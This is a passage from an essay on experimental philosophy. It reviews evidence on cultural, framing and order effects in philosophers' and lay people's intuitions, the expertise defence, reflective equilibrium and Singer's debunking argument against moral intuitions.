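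His most instructive example concerns side effects. Americans are more likely to say that someone caused a side effect intentionally when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even if the person did not care about it either way. Erin Robbins and colleagues found the opposite pattern in some Pacific societies when they told a story about a High Chief. When they told people in Samoa and Vanuatu the same story with a commoner in place of the chief, far fewer said that he had helped intentionally. They concluded that people there have much the same idea of acting intentionally as Americans do, but a different attitude to chiefs.

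That explanation supports Knobe's claim about the underlying idea, but it raises a concern about the method of cases. A philosopher who tests a theory on one story usually can't tell which verdicts come from the idea under study and which come from attitudes toward a character.

Gender is a fairer test than either list, because Toni Adleberg and colleagues examined 14 cases in which others had suggested that men's and women's intuitions differ. The researchers found a difference in one, about whether we could be brains in vats.

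Both sides agree that groups sometimes differ in their intuitions. Surveys can help establish how large the differences typically are, but surveys alone can't determine how large a difference must be before philosophers should change their methods.

In one thought experiment about names, John has heard only that Kurt Gödel proved a famous theorem. In the story, a man called Schmidt really proved it, and Gödel stole the manuscript. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about Schmidt or about the thief? In 2004 researchers reported that Westerners were divided but that most Asian participants answered "Schmidt". Later studies found a much smaller gap. When Knobe pooled the data on this and other stories about names, 56 per cent of Western answers and 45 per cent of Asian answers fitted the theory that John means the thief. If that theory is right, 44 per cent of the Western answers and 55 per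 cent of the Asian answers were wrong, so disagreement within each culture accounts for far more error than the 11-point gap between them.

Stich and Machery point out that all the studies of group differences that Knobe cites as failing to replicate come from just two papers, both written to challenge the use of intuition. Those papers attracted people who wanted to check them, but as far as Stich and Machery know, nobody had tried to replicate the studies of cultures and children that Knobe relied on in 2019.

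In a broader check on experimental philosophy, Florian Cova and many colleagues repeated 40 published experiments and got the original result about 70 per cent of the time, which is fairly good. Some of the failures to replicate may be mistakes. Machery and two colleagues later argued that one of them, about names and love, came from too small a sample.

### Pulled both ways

Knobe claims that intuitions are stable, but he notes that this doesn't make them true. His main example is free will. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and asked people in many countries whether someone in that universe could have free will. In Knobe's reanalysis of the answers, 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no, with no significant difference between regions. Whichever answer is correct, about half of the participants in every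 region were wrong.

He suspects that the same person feels drawn to both answers. An even split does not show this, because each half might feel sure of its answer. Better evidence comes from an experiment that he and Nichols published in 2007. They described a similar universe and asked some people whether anyone in it could be fully morally responsible for what they do. Most said no. They asked others about Bill, a man in that universe who kills his wife and children, and most said that he is fully morally responsible. They assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have been much alike. If a majority of people would give the first answer and a majority would give the second, at least some would give both, even though the two answers contradict each other.

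This is a problem for anyone defending common sense about free will. Even if Reid was right that people start out convinced they act freely, it doesn't follow that they share a view about whether they would still be free if earlier events determined everything they did. A Moorean argument needs a belief that nearly everyone holds firmly, and on this question people seem to be split about evenly between two beliefs.

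Researchers have found no comparable variation in people's belief that hands and tables exist. The experiments described here are mostly about unusual imaginary cases, so they give little reason to think that belief in tables varies from place to place.

### Wording and order

If the order in which you read two stories changes your judgment about which person behaved worse, at least one of your judgments is mistaken, because the order doesn't affect how they behaved. Psychologists call such influences framing effects, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that they show our moral intuitions are too unreliable to be justified without supporting reasons.

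Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the answer depends on how often the frame changes the judgment. In one study she discusses, Nick sells Kathy a car that he knows may well break down, and lies to her about it. Among people who first read a version in which Kathy is a stranger and last read one in which she is a friend, 88 per cent judged it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66 per cent of those who read the versions in the opposite order. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined about 22 per cent of the judgments. The average across all the studies she collected was about 20 per cent, so about 80 per cent of judgments would have stayed the same under a different frame. She is inclined to think that this makes moral intuitions reliable enough to have some initial justification.

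Her figure measures how stable the judgments are, not how often they are true. Averaged over the two orders, 77 per cent of people thought it worse to lie to a friend, so either 77 per cent or 23 per cent were right. Another study used the story in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man off a footbridge. Pushing him was acceptable to 46 per cent of people when they read the story second and 48 per cent when they read it first. The order made no significant difference, yet about half of the people were wrong, whichever answer is correct.

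The 22 per cent may also be too low. If the order pushes 34 people out of 100 one way and 12 the other, the totals differ by only 22, although 46 people have changed their minds. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) similarly object that subtracting one group's total from another's hides differences between individuals.

One review covers 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether people respond differently when a story describes its outcomes as gains or as losses. In the best-known example, by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 per cent favoured the first programme. Only 22 per cent favoured it when the description said that 400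 people would die, although the outcomes were the same.

Few experiments have produced a shift this large. When different groups read the two wordings, their answers differed on average by 0.50 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread). If opinion is evenly divided overall, this is roughly the difference between 60 per cent and 40 per cent saying yes. The published studies probably exaggerate the effect, because small studies that found little seem to be missing. A statistical correction that adds 93 hypothetical missing results reduces the average difference to 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly 55 per cent against 45.

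McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. But their uncorrected figure amounts to a shift of about 20 percentage points, much like hers, and their corrected figure is about half that. Their main disagreement with her is about how much unreliability is too much. They say this can depend on the stakes, since an error rate that is harmless in a seminar may be intolerable when a judgment could break up a family.

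Their average is also better evidence about one story than about morality in general, because around 85 per cent of the results in their comparison of story types come from the disease problem or a variation on it. The disease problem asks people which programme they favour, and Demaree-Cotton had left it out because choosing a programme is not the same as judging that it is morally right.

Other experiments have looked for changes in the same person's judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that comparing different groups is not enough to measure the extent of framing effects accurately. They tested four kinds of framing, giving the same people both frames, and think the results strengthen the case against moral judgment. *Moral preference reversals* reports how people judged two killings. In one, somebody kills a person directly to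 save many others, and in the other, somebody kills a person indirectly to save a few. People who rated each killing on its own thought the direct one was worse, but when they considered the two together, they thought the indirect one was worse, perhaps because they could now see how many more lives the direct killing saved.

Reading stories side by side at least gives people more information, so their second verdict may be better. It is harder to say this about reading a story in a different language. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled results from 9,672 people and found that participants give slightly more utilitarian verdicts in a foreign language than in their own. The effect was 0.23 overall and 0.32 for dilemmas in which the agent harms someone up close, but there was no reliable effect for everyday moral questions.

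The way a case is framed can also weaken an intuition without reversing it. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that this is a problem for moral philosophers even if verdicts are mostly stable. Such weakening would matter a good deal to a Moorean, whose argument depends on how much more certain one belief is than another.

### Whether to stop relying on cases

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about most of the cases they use. He thinks people are good at telling who knows what in everyday life, but that philosophers' cases are unusual and often separate things that normally go together, such as having good evidence and being right for the reason one thinks.

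His second argument applies even if we cannot measure accuracy. In the hospital study, conscientious people judged Paul differently from others, and it is hard to see why either group's verdict should count for more. Machery and colleagues say that we ought to suspend judgment if we have no reason to prefer one group's judgment to another's.

Suspending judgment goes too far if people are right more often than not. Suppose each verdict about a kind of case has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and a theory conflicts with three of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three verdicts are false is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. So three moderately reliable verdicts can count heavily against a theory that has little in its favour. The errors may not be independent, though, since one heuristic could produce all three.

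A philosopher who uses this reply also needs a reason to think that accuracy is 70 per cent and not 30, because a survey in which 70 people out of 100 agree fits both figures. In the Paul Jones case, there is some reason to side with the majority, because people have a lot of practice in judging who knows what, and those who are better at catching their own mistakes more often deny that he knows. Machery's own study is therefore among the better evidence for keeping Gettier's verdict. Knobe reports that more reflective people, in Asia as well as the West, also more often say that nobody could be free in a determined universe. But people have had no practice in judging who is free in such a universe, and there is no clear majority to side with.

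## Whether philosophers have better intuitions

Most of the people in these surveys were not philosophers. Some philosophers reply that the results are therefore weak evidence about their own intuitions, which they say training has improved. This reply, the expertise defence, usually rests on a comparison with other fields. Nobody would give up a method in mathematics because untrained people were bad at it, and Williamson has compared philosophy students, who learn to apply general concepts to particular examples, with law students. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, notes that the comparison can make philosophical expertise plausible without identifying the skill that training improves.

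The defence has to show that philosophers' verdicts differ from other people's and also that they are more accurate, which is harder to show. In the story about Gödel and the stolen theorem, for example, Edouard Machery found that philosophers of language were more likely than comparably educated lay people to say that John means the thief. Linguists who study conversation or the history of languages leaned the other way. Both groups study language for a living, so if the question has one right answer, training has made one group worse at answering it.

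### When practice makes a hunch trustworthy

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and the psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions are very good. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's hunch, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably go with whatever the expert is judging. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

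On their account, a skilled hunch is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a pattern stored in memory, and a chess master has stored an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 of them. A nurse who suspects that an infant has sepsis soon learns from the blood test whether the hunch was right. Stock traders also get plenty of feedback, but their environment isn't regular enough for them to develop skilled hunches, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

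It is hard to say whether ethics is regular in this sense, but the feedback is clearly missing, because nobody can check a judgment like the one about Thomson's surgeon. We do get feedback on judgments about knowledge, since we often find out whether somebody who claimed to know the way really did. But everyone gets that kind of practice, so it gives philosophers no advantage.

Philosophers learn quickly whether their colleagues agree with them, but such confirmation can mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example from Robin Hogarth about an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true. Agreement among philosophers could be similarly misleading if they have taught one another the verdicts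 they agree on.

Philosophers get much better feedback on whether an argument is valid than on whether an intuition is right, because a colleague can point to the faulty step in an argument. They could therefore be experts at assessing arguments and no better than anyone else at judging whether a surgeon acted wrongly. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is normal in most professions. Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Professionals often don't notice the limits of their skill, since they can feel just as confident beyond them.

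### Push, Drop and Switch

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers' verdicts are more stable than other people's. One of their pairs of stories came from the trolley problem. In Switch, as in Thomson's bystander case, you flip a switch to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto one. In Push, as on the footbridge, you push a heavy man into its path. People rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. These are the percentages who gave both actions the same rating:

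| Group | Switch first | Push first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People outside universities | 53 | 68 |
| Academics in other subjects | 55 | 71 |
| Philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50 | 75 |

The order in which people consider the two cases affects their verdict on Switch more than their verdict on Push. People who start with Switch tend to approve of flipping the switch, but they still condemn pushing the man. If they have just condemned pushing him, they tend to condemn flipping the switch as well.

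The order made at least as much difference to philosophers as to the others. The philosophers' disagreement with each other is also a problem for the expertise defence. Assuming the two orders were equally common, about 63 per cent of philosophers rated the actions the same and 37 per cent did not. So if there is a right answer about whether the actions are equally bad, at least 37 per cent of the philosophers got it wrong, not counting any who saw a difference too small to show on the scale.

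In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. In place of Push, some participants saw Drop, a story in which you pull a lever that drops someone through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley story, compared with 49 seconds for the others.

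The order of the scenarios still affected participants' ratings. Across all participants, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect was smaller among philosophers or among people who had to wait.

The order effect was no smaller among specialists. About a hundred of the participants were philosophy professors specializing in ethics. Of these, 26 per cent rated the two actions the same when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The larger shift among specialists could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem, or that they already had a stable opinion about it, showed effects at least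 as large as the rest.

The same people answered a version of the disease problem in which they chose between saving 200 of 800 people and a one-quarter chance of saving them all. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the description gave the number who would die, compared with 32 per cent when it gave the number who would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent, a slightly smaller difference.

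These shifts are larger than those for the trolley stories, but they are weaker evidence of error. Both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone who thinks they are equally good makes no mistake in choosing either, even if the wording tips the choice. The psychologist David Mandel also suggests that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people read, but answers to that problem were closer to an even split. They also think philosophers who knew the problem would have understood that the numbers were exact.

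### Whether familiar cases are a fair test

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that a change of verdict may reflect learning. Someone who reads Push first may notice that flipping the switch also kills a person, and it isn't irrational to then judge Switch differently. They add that order affects perception too, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel replies that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything new about the trolley problem from a short questionnaire. He agrees that some order effects are harmless and thinks what matters is how large and common they are.

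Rini raises a different objection, that philosophers are doing a different task when they respond to familiar cases. Suppose you ask Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child and give nothing to the distant poor. It would be strange if he asked for a moment to work out his answer, because he has been writing about the question for decades and can simply remember it. Lay people have to form a judgment on the spot, but a philosopher who knows the trolley problem should only have to recall one, and the order in which the cases are presented shouldn't affect what she recalls.

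Since the order affected philosophers, Rini infers that many of them had no settled verdict to remember. Some may never have formed one, and others may react differently from one occasion to the next. She thinks this does no harm to philosophy as long as these philosophers don't base their theories on such intuitions.

The follow-up study was partly a response to this objection, so it asked philosophers whether their opinions were stable. Rini doubts that the question picked out the right people, because few professionals like to call their opinions unstable. She would rather test philosophers who rely on particular intuitions in their own work and believe those intuitions are reliable.

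Schwitzgebel concedes that somebody like Frances Kamm, who has published a great deal on such cases, probably wouldn't change her verdicts with the order in which the cases were presented. But he thinks her audience matters more, because the professors and graduate students who read her decide whether her arguments catch on. If their verdicts are unstable, so is the reception of her work. This seems a good answer to a defence of philosophy as a whole, though a few specialists may still have better intuitions than everyone else.

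It is also fair to object that philosophers rarely judge a series of cases in a questionnaire, without any theory in view. But order may affect them outside experiments too. Many moral philosophers share Thomson's judgment that the bystander may turn the trolley even when the side track loops back towards the five. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post about the 2012 study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), the philosopher Mike Otsuka suspects that this is partly because they met the loop just after the ordinary trolley case. He once showed undergraduates a case like Push first and then a version of the loop, and most of those who raised their hands thought it wrong to kill the one person in either, though a show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found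 no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

### A shark, five swimmers and a fisherman

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and lay people for five kinds of bias. In one story, Carl sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can draw it away by making loud noises, but this would send it towards a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises. For half of them, the statement ended by mentioning that the five swimmers would be saved, and for the others, that the fisherman would be killed.

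The ending had a significant effect on lay people but not on philosophers. The wording of a disease problem influenced both groups. In a story testing whether people judge their own actions differently from someone else's, neither group showed a significant effect, although earlier experiments had reported this bias in philosophers. Across all five stories, wording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

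The shark story is the best evidence here for the expertise defence, but it is fairly weak. A significant effect in one group but not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. Wiegmann also acknowledged, in reply to a question from Schwitzgebel, that the story's result would not survive a correction for testing several biases at once, though he said he would still bet on it.

Horvath and Wiegmann think that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but that nobody can tell by reflection alone which ones. They expect at most a piecemeal defence, in which experiments show that philosophers resist a particular influence in particular circumstances. They also point out that philosophers and non-philosophers gave similar verdicts overall, without the stark differences one would expect between experts and beginners in chess or mathematics.

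### Seven surveys in Warsaw

Comparing philosophers with other people at a single point in time can't show what caused any difference in their intuitions. People with unusual intuitions may be more likely to study philosophy, or students who disagree with the textbook may drop out. To test these possibilities, researchers at the University of Warsaw surveyed 226 undergraduates in philosophy and cognitive science seven times over three and a half years, asking about the same ten cases each time. They published the results in 2023. The cognitive science students were an imperfect comparison group because they also had to take some philosophy courses.

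The clearest changes came after the first semester, when the philosophy students had taken epistemology. Most students in both groups had at first denied that the person in a Gettier case has knowledge. The philosophy students now denied it more firmly, by about 1.6 points on a scale from −5 to 5, while the comparison group's answers hardly changed.

In another case, a driver looks at a real barn in an area full of fake ones that he couldn't tell apart from it. New students tended to say he knows there is a barn, but after the course the philosophy students tended to say he doesn't, which is the textbook answer.

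If the students had become better at judging knowledge in general, their verdicts on other cases about knowledge should have changed too. The survey included one such case that the course had not covered, in which a device in a man's head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he doesn't know why. The philosophy students' verdicts on it changed little. Their verdicts on Nozick's experience machine, which they also hadn't studied in class, did not change significantly even after two semesters of ethics.

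The researchers conclude that most of the changes came from students adopting the standard answers their teachers had presented, not from a new skill. They found no sign that students with unorthodox intuitions were more likely to drop out. But their explanation doesn't fit the results for Thomson's best-known case about abortion, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. After a semester of ethics, the philosophy students moved towards thinking you must stay connected, the opposite of Thomson's view, and a semester later they had moved back.

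A student can also adopt the standard answer for a good reason. A lecturer who explains why Gettier's Smith was merely lucky gives an argument, which may be sound. The student would then judge Smith's case better without having better intuitions about new cases. The expertise defence requires those better intuitions, because philosophers keep inventing cases and trusting their reactions to them. Such intuitions may develop later, in graduate school or after years of research, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results for professors provide no evidence that they do.

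The Warsaw results also suggest that agreement among philosophers is better evidence in some cases than in others. Before their first lecture, most of the students already denied that the person in the Gettier case has knowledge, so teaching can't be the only reason philosophers agree about it. Their agreement about the fake-barn case looks much more like something they learned from one another.

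### Better reasoning from the same intuitions

There is stronger evidence that studying philosophy improves reasoning. Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, used records of 649,511 American undergraduates, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students with high verbal scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, were more likely to choose philosophy, so a simple comparison of graduates would be misleading. Prinzing and Vazquez therefore adjusted for these scores.

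After the adjustment, philosophy majors averaged 573 out of 800 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school, compared with 540 for everyone else. On the LSAT, the law school test, which is mostly about logic, they averaged 157, compared with 155. They ranked first among 57 majors on both, but thirtieth on the mathematical part of the GRE. In later cohorts, they ranked first among 62 majors on a questionnaire about habits such as curiosity and intellectual rigour, after adjustment for their answers as new students.

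The data are not experimental, and Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that the SAT has no logic section, so the philosophy majors may already have been better at logic when they arrived. The questionnaire relies on what students say about themselves, and philosophy courses may teach them to describe themselves as curious. Still, the test results are good evidence of some benefit. They don't conflict with the Warsaw results, because none of these tests measures judgments about cases like the surgeon or the fake barn.

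Someone can reason better than others without having better intuitions. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1971 study that asked expert statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various experiments would need. The statisticians relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew how to calculate the right number. Tversky and Kahneman, who ran the study, advised researchers to calculate it instead.

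Philosophers have no such calculation for the trolley cases, and skilled reasoning could even spread a mistake from one judgement to another. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study also asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62 per cent accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. The order of the stories seems to have changed some philosophers' verdicts and led them to choose a principle to match. Lay people's views of the doctrine did not depend on the order, perhaps because many of them didn't see how it applied to the stories.

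The follow-up did not reproduce this result. In it, 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after reading Switch first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. But it found a similar effect with another principle. Philosophers were randomly assigned to read about either the trapdoor or the push. Of those who read about the trapdoor, 32 per cent said that it is morally better to harm someone face to face than from a distance, compared with 22 per cent of those who read about the push.

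## Whether to revise the case or the principle

Philosophers are often right to revise a principle to fit their judgment about a case, as most of them did after Gettier. But the order in which they read two trolley cases is a bad reason to revise one. When a judgment about a case conflicts with a principle and an experiment didn't cause the conflict, philosophers still have to revise one or the other, and they disagree about which it should usually be.

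### Starting from cases or from principles

Kelly's *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner* (the French translation of his 2005 paper) discusses a contrast that Roderick Chisholm drew in 1973 between two approaches to knowledge. Particularists start with judgments about cases, such as that I know my own name but don't know who the next president will be, and hold that a theory of knowledge has to fit them. Methodists start with a principle about what knowledge requires and use it to decide who knows what. Chisholm's model particularist was Moore, and his model methodist was David Hume, who started from the principle that knowledge comes from experience and was prepared to deny that people know things they take for granted. Chisholm thought nobody could choose between the two approaches without begging the question.

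Kelly points out that most philosophers are somewhere between pure particularism and pure methodism. A pure particularist would have no reason to choose between two principles that fit the cases equally well, even if one was plausible and the other absurdly contrived, and a pure methodist could never accept a counterexample.

Reflective equilibrium, which Nelson Goodman proposed in the 1950s for reasoning about the future and John Rawls later made famous in ethics, is a procedure for people in the middle:

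1. Collect the judgments you accept after careful thought, both about cases and about principles.
2. Look for conflicts between them.
3. Where you find one, revise whichever judgment is less credible.
4. See whether the revision causes new conflicts, and continue until none are left.

Sometimes philosophers revise the principle. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century held that a statement about the world is meaningful only if observation could verify it. On a strict reading, this makes "all ravens are black" meaningless, because nobody can inspect every raven that will ever live. But the sentence plainly means something, so the positivists had to abandon the strict principle. Kelly notes that they abandoned one version after another for similar reasons, although they were willing to overrule ordinary judgments about meaning in other cases.

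Sometimes we should revise our judgment about the case. Rinard describes a man who thinks that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. He then learns in a class that the tosses are independent. Five heads followed by a tail has a probability of 1/64, and so does a run of six heads, so after five heads the next toss is equally likely to land either way. Once he understands this, he should give up his judgment about that run and every other run of heads.

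### The smallest change

Step 3 gives no way to tell which judgment is less credible. Gilbert Harman's version of the method adds a preference for small revisions. As Kelly quotes him, we should look for "the least change that will best promote the coherence" of our views. This favours common sense, because accepting a sceptic's argument would mean giving up thousands of beliefs about what you know, while you can reject it by giving up one premise.

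Rinard objects with a story about a villager who has never left home. A stranger called Alice tells him about the birds she saw in Costa Rica. His friend Bert, who has always been right about who is lying, says that Alice has never been there. The villager should obviously believe Bert. Now suppose that Bert speaks up only after Alice has spent many evenings describing her travels all over the world. The villager should still believe him, even though he would have to give up almost everything he believes about life outside the village, and deciding that Bert was wrong for once would change his beliefs much less.

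Harman could reply that it is incoherent for the villager to trust Bert in general but not here. But the villager can make his beliefs coherent, while changing hardly any of them, by deciding without evidence that Bert is jealous of Alice.

Rinard concludes that the number of beliefs that depend on Alice's honesty is no reason to think she is honest. If all our beliefs about tables and trees similarly depend on trusting our senses, a defender of common sense can't support that trust by pointing out how many beliefs depend on it.

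### When the errors fit together

A set of beliefs can be coherent and wrong. Members of a slave-owning society might believe that some people are born to serve, and judge in each case that a master may sell his slaves. The principle and the case judgments support each other, so the society's members could be in reflective equilibrium without noticing anything wrong.

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) quotes and tries to answer a general objection of this kind from Sharon Street. She argues that if most of our values were distorted to begin with, assessing some of them by others is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Huemer replies with an example about witnesses. Six people see a getaway car and separately report its license plate number. Two give the same number, and the other four each give a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, yet the detective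 can be confident in the number that two of them agree on, because if witnesses picked six-character numbers at random, the chance that any two of the six would match is about one in 145 million.

Agreement among people's intuitions is evidence that the intuitions are correct only if people formed them independently. People who grew up in the same culture, or who use the same heuristic, may all make the same mistake. Slave owners, for example, agreed with one another that slavery was permissible.

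Kelly does not advocate reflective equilibrium, but he defends it against this objection with the argument he used to defend his own method in the case of tables, that no method can make up for a bad enough starting point. He is right, but some methods may do better than others when the starting point is only moderately bad. For example, slave owners who asked where their beliefs came from and who profited from them would have had a reason to doubt those beliefs.

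Norman Daniels's "wide" reflective equilibrium takes into account arguments about whether an intuition deserves trust. Director's *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* proposes a still wider version meant to limit the influence of biases. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, does not object to a version of reflective equilibrium that would let us reject all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks it would then hardly be a distinctive method.

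### One principle against many cases

Kelly's 2005 argument against scepticism is about how much weight cases should get. A sceptic needs some general principle, perhaps that you don't know something unless you can reliably tell it apart from the alternatives. Kelly's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The sceptic's principle conflicts with a great many firm case judgments, such as that Moore knows he has hands.
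2. The sceptic thinks it reasonable to keep the principle anyway, and would think so whichever examples Moore had chosen.
3. This amounts to giving case judgments no significant weight against principles.
4. Elsewhere, philosophers give them a lot of weight. Nearly all of them dropped a very plausible theory of knowledge because of Gettier's cases.
5. So the sceptic is relying on a method that philosophers rightly reject everywhere else.

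People often accuse Mooreans of dogmatism, but Kelly thinks the charge fits the sceptic better, since the sceptic keeps a principle after it has failed the usual test.

Rinard takes Kelly to be committed to the view that a principle must always give way when it conflicts with many case judgments. The man with the coin is one counterexample, and she gives another that is much closer to scepticism. Somebody who has never studied philosophy sees a book on a table in good light. He thinks he is justified in being *certain* that it is there, and he thinks the same about countless other things. A philosopher tells him about evil demons who make people see books that don't exist. He had never considered this possibility, and he can't definitively rule it out. The philosopher then suggests that nobody is justified in being certain of something unless they can rule out every way it could be false.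 Rinard expects most epistemologists to agree that he should accept this principle and withdraw all those judgments about certainty. The sceptic asks him to do the same with his judgments about knowledge.

Kelly's conclusion is weaker than the one Rinard attacks. He says only that *some* case judgments are firm enough to defeat a principle, and her examples don't refute that. But they show that to defeat the sceptic, he also has to explain why judgments about knowledge are not like the ones about certainty. One difference is that people tend to stop claiming certainty when they learn about the demon, while most epistemologists have understood the sceptic's argument and still think they know there is a book on the table. That is some evidence that the judgment about knowledge doesn't come from a failure of imagination.

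### Singer's case against intuitions

Peter Singer thinks philosophers give far too much weight to judgments about particular moral cases. Rawls compared a moral theory to a scientific theory that has to fit the data. Singer objects that a moral theory is meant for deciding what to do, not for explaining why we think as we do, and that the best one might contradict all our moral intuitions.

Singer begins with a study in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once, on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly say it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest the siblings might be hurt, although the story says they were not. In the end, many say they can't explain it but just know it is wrong. Joshua Greene, a psychologist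 whose work Singer relies on, thinks people often make up their reasons afterwards. Greene cites an experiment in which people chose among several pairs of tights and explained their choice by the knit or the elasticity. The tights were identical, and people preferred the ones on the right.

Thomson also kept a verdict after her explanations of it failed, so Haidt's participants could be right about the siblings. But they did not base their verdict on reasons that the story had already ruled out.

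Greene and his colleagues tried to find out what produces such verdicts, in studies that Berker (2009) describes in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. In two experiments published in 2001, each with nine participants, people read between 53 and 61 short dilemmas, some of them not about morality, and pressed a button to say whether an action was appropriate. Meanwhile, an fMRI scanner measured blood oxygen to estimate how active each part of their brain was. A study in 2004 added 32 people. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person and did not just redirect an existing threat. Pushing a man off a footbridge therefore counts as personal, but steering a trolley onto another track does not, because it only redirects the trolley.

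Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones in areas associated with abstract reasoning and problem-solving. Greene argues that the thought of pushing the man provokes an emotional reaction, while people judge the steering case by calmly comparing one death with five. He predicted that people who approved of a personal harm would take longer to answer, because they first had to overcome that reaction. They took 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 for people who disapproved.

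### How Greene's findings have held up

Berker argues that the response times don't support the prediction, because the researchers averaged them across very different dilemmas. The personal dilemmas included both the footbridge and a case in which an architect wonders whether to push his unpleasant boss off a building. Suppose that 20 people consider the architect's case and all say no after 3 seconds. They then consider the footbridge, where 10 say yes and 10 say no, and everyone takes 7 seconds. The average is 7 seconds for yes and about 4.3 seconds for no, although both answers took the same time in the footbridge case. The researchers should have compared the times for yes and no within each dilemma and then averaged the differences.

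The brain scans also didn't fit the theory neatly. Activity in the posterior cingulate, an area associated with emotion, was linked to *approving* of personal harms. Greene suggested that emotion works like an alarm in people who condemn pushing the man and more like a currency in those who approve. Berker finds no evidence for this beyond Greene's own impression of how the cases feel.

Other experiments gave the general theory better support. Doing a demanding mental task while judging the cases slowed people's approval of harming one person to save more, but not their disapproval. Patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion approved of personal harms more often than other people. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions* takes this as a sign that emotion helps cause the usual verdict rather than merely accompanying it. In another experiment,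 people who had just watched a comedy sketch were more willing to push the man than people who had watched a dull documentary, but they were not more willing to steer the trolley.

There is fairly good evidence that emotion affects people's verdicts on the footbridge case, though it doesn't come from the response times that Singer found most telling. None of these experiments shows which verdict is right. A comedy sketch is irrelevant to whether you may push someone to his death, but watching one could have made people better or worse at judging whether you may.

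### A debunking argument

Singer gets from psychology to ethics by way of evolution. For most of human history, he says, people could kill one another only at close quarters, by hitting, strangling or pushing. We have therefore inherited a strong emotional reaction to that kind of violence, but none to throwing switches. His reasoning is a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief deserves less trust because what caused it has no connection with its truth:

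1. People judge pushing the man to be worse than diverting the trolley because violence at close quarters provokes a strong emotional reaction.
2. People have this reaction because their ancestors lived with that kind of violence and not with switches.
3. Whether our ancestors could have killed in a certain way makes no difference to whether it is wrong to kill in that way.
4. So the difference between the two verdicts comes from something that has no bearing on right and wrong.
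5. If a verdict comes from something that has no bearing on right and wrong, it is not evidence about right and wrong.
6. So the verdict that you may not push the man is not evidence against utilitarianism.

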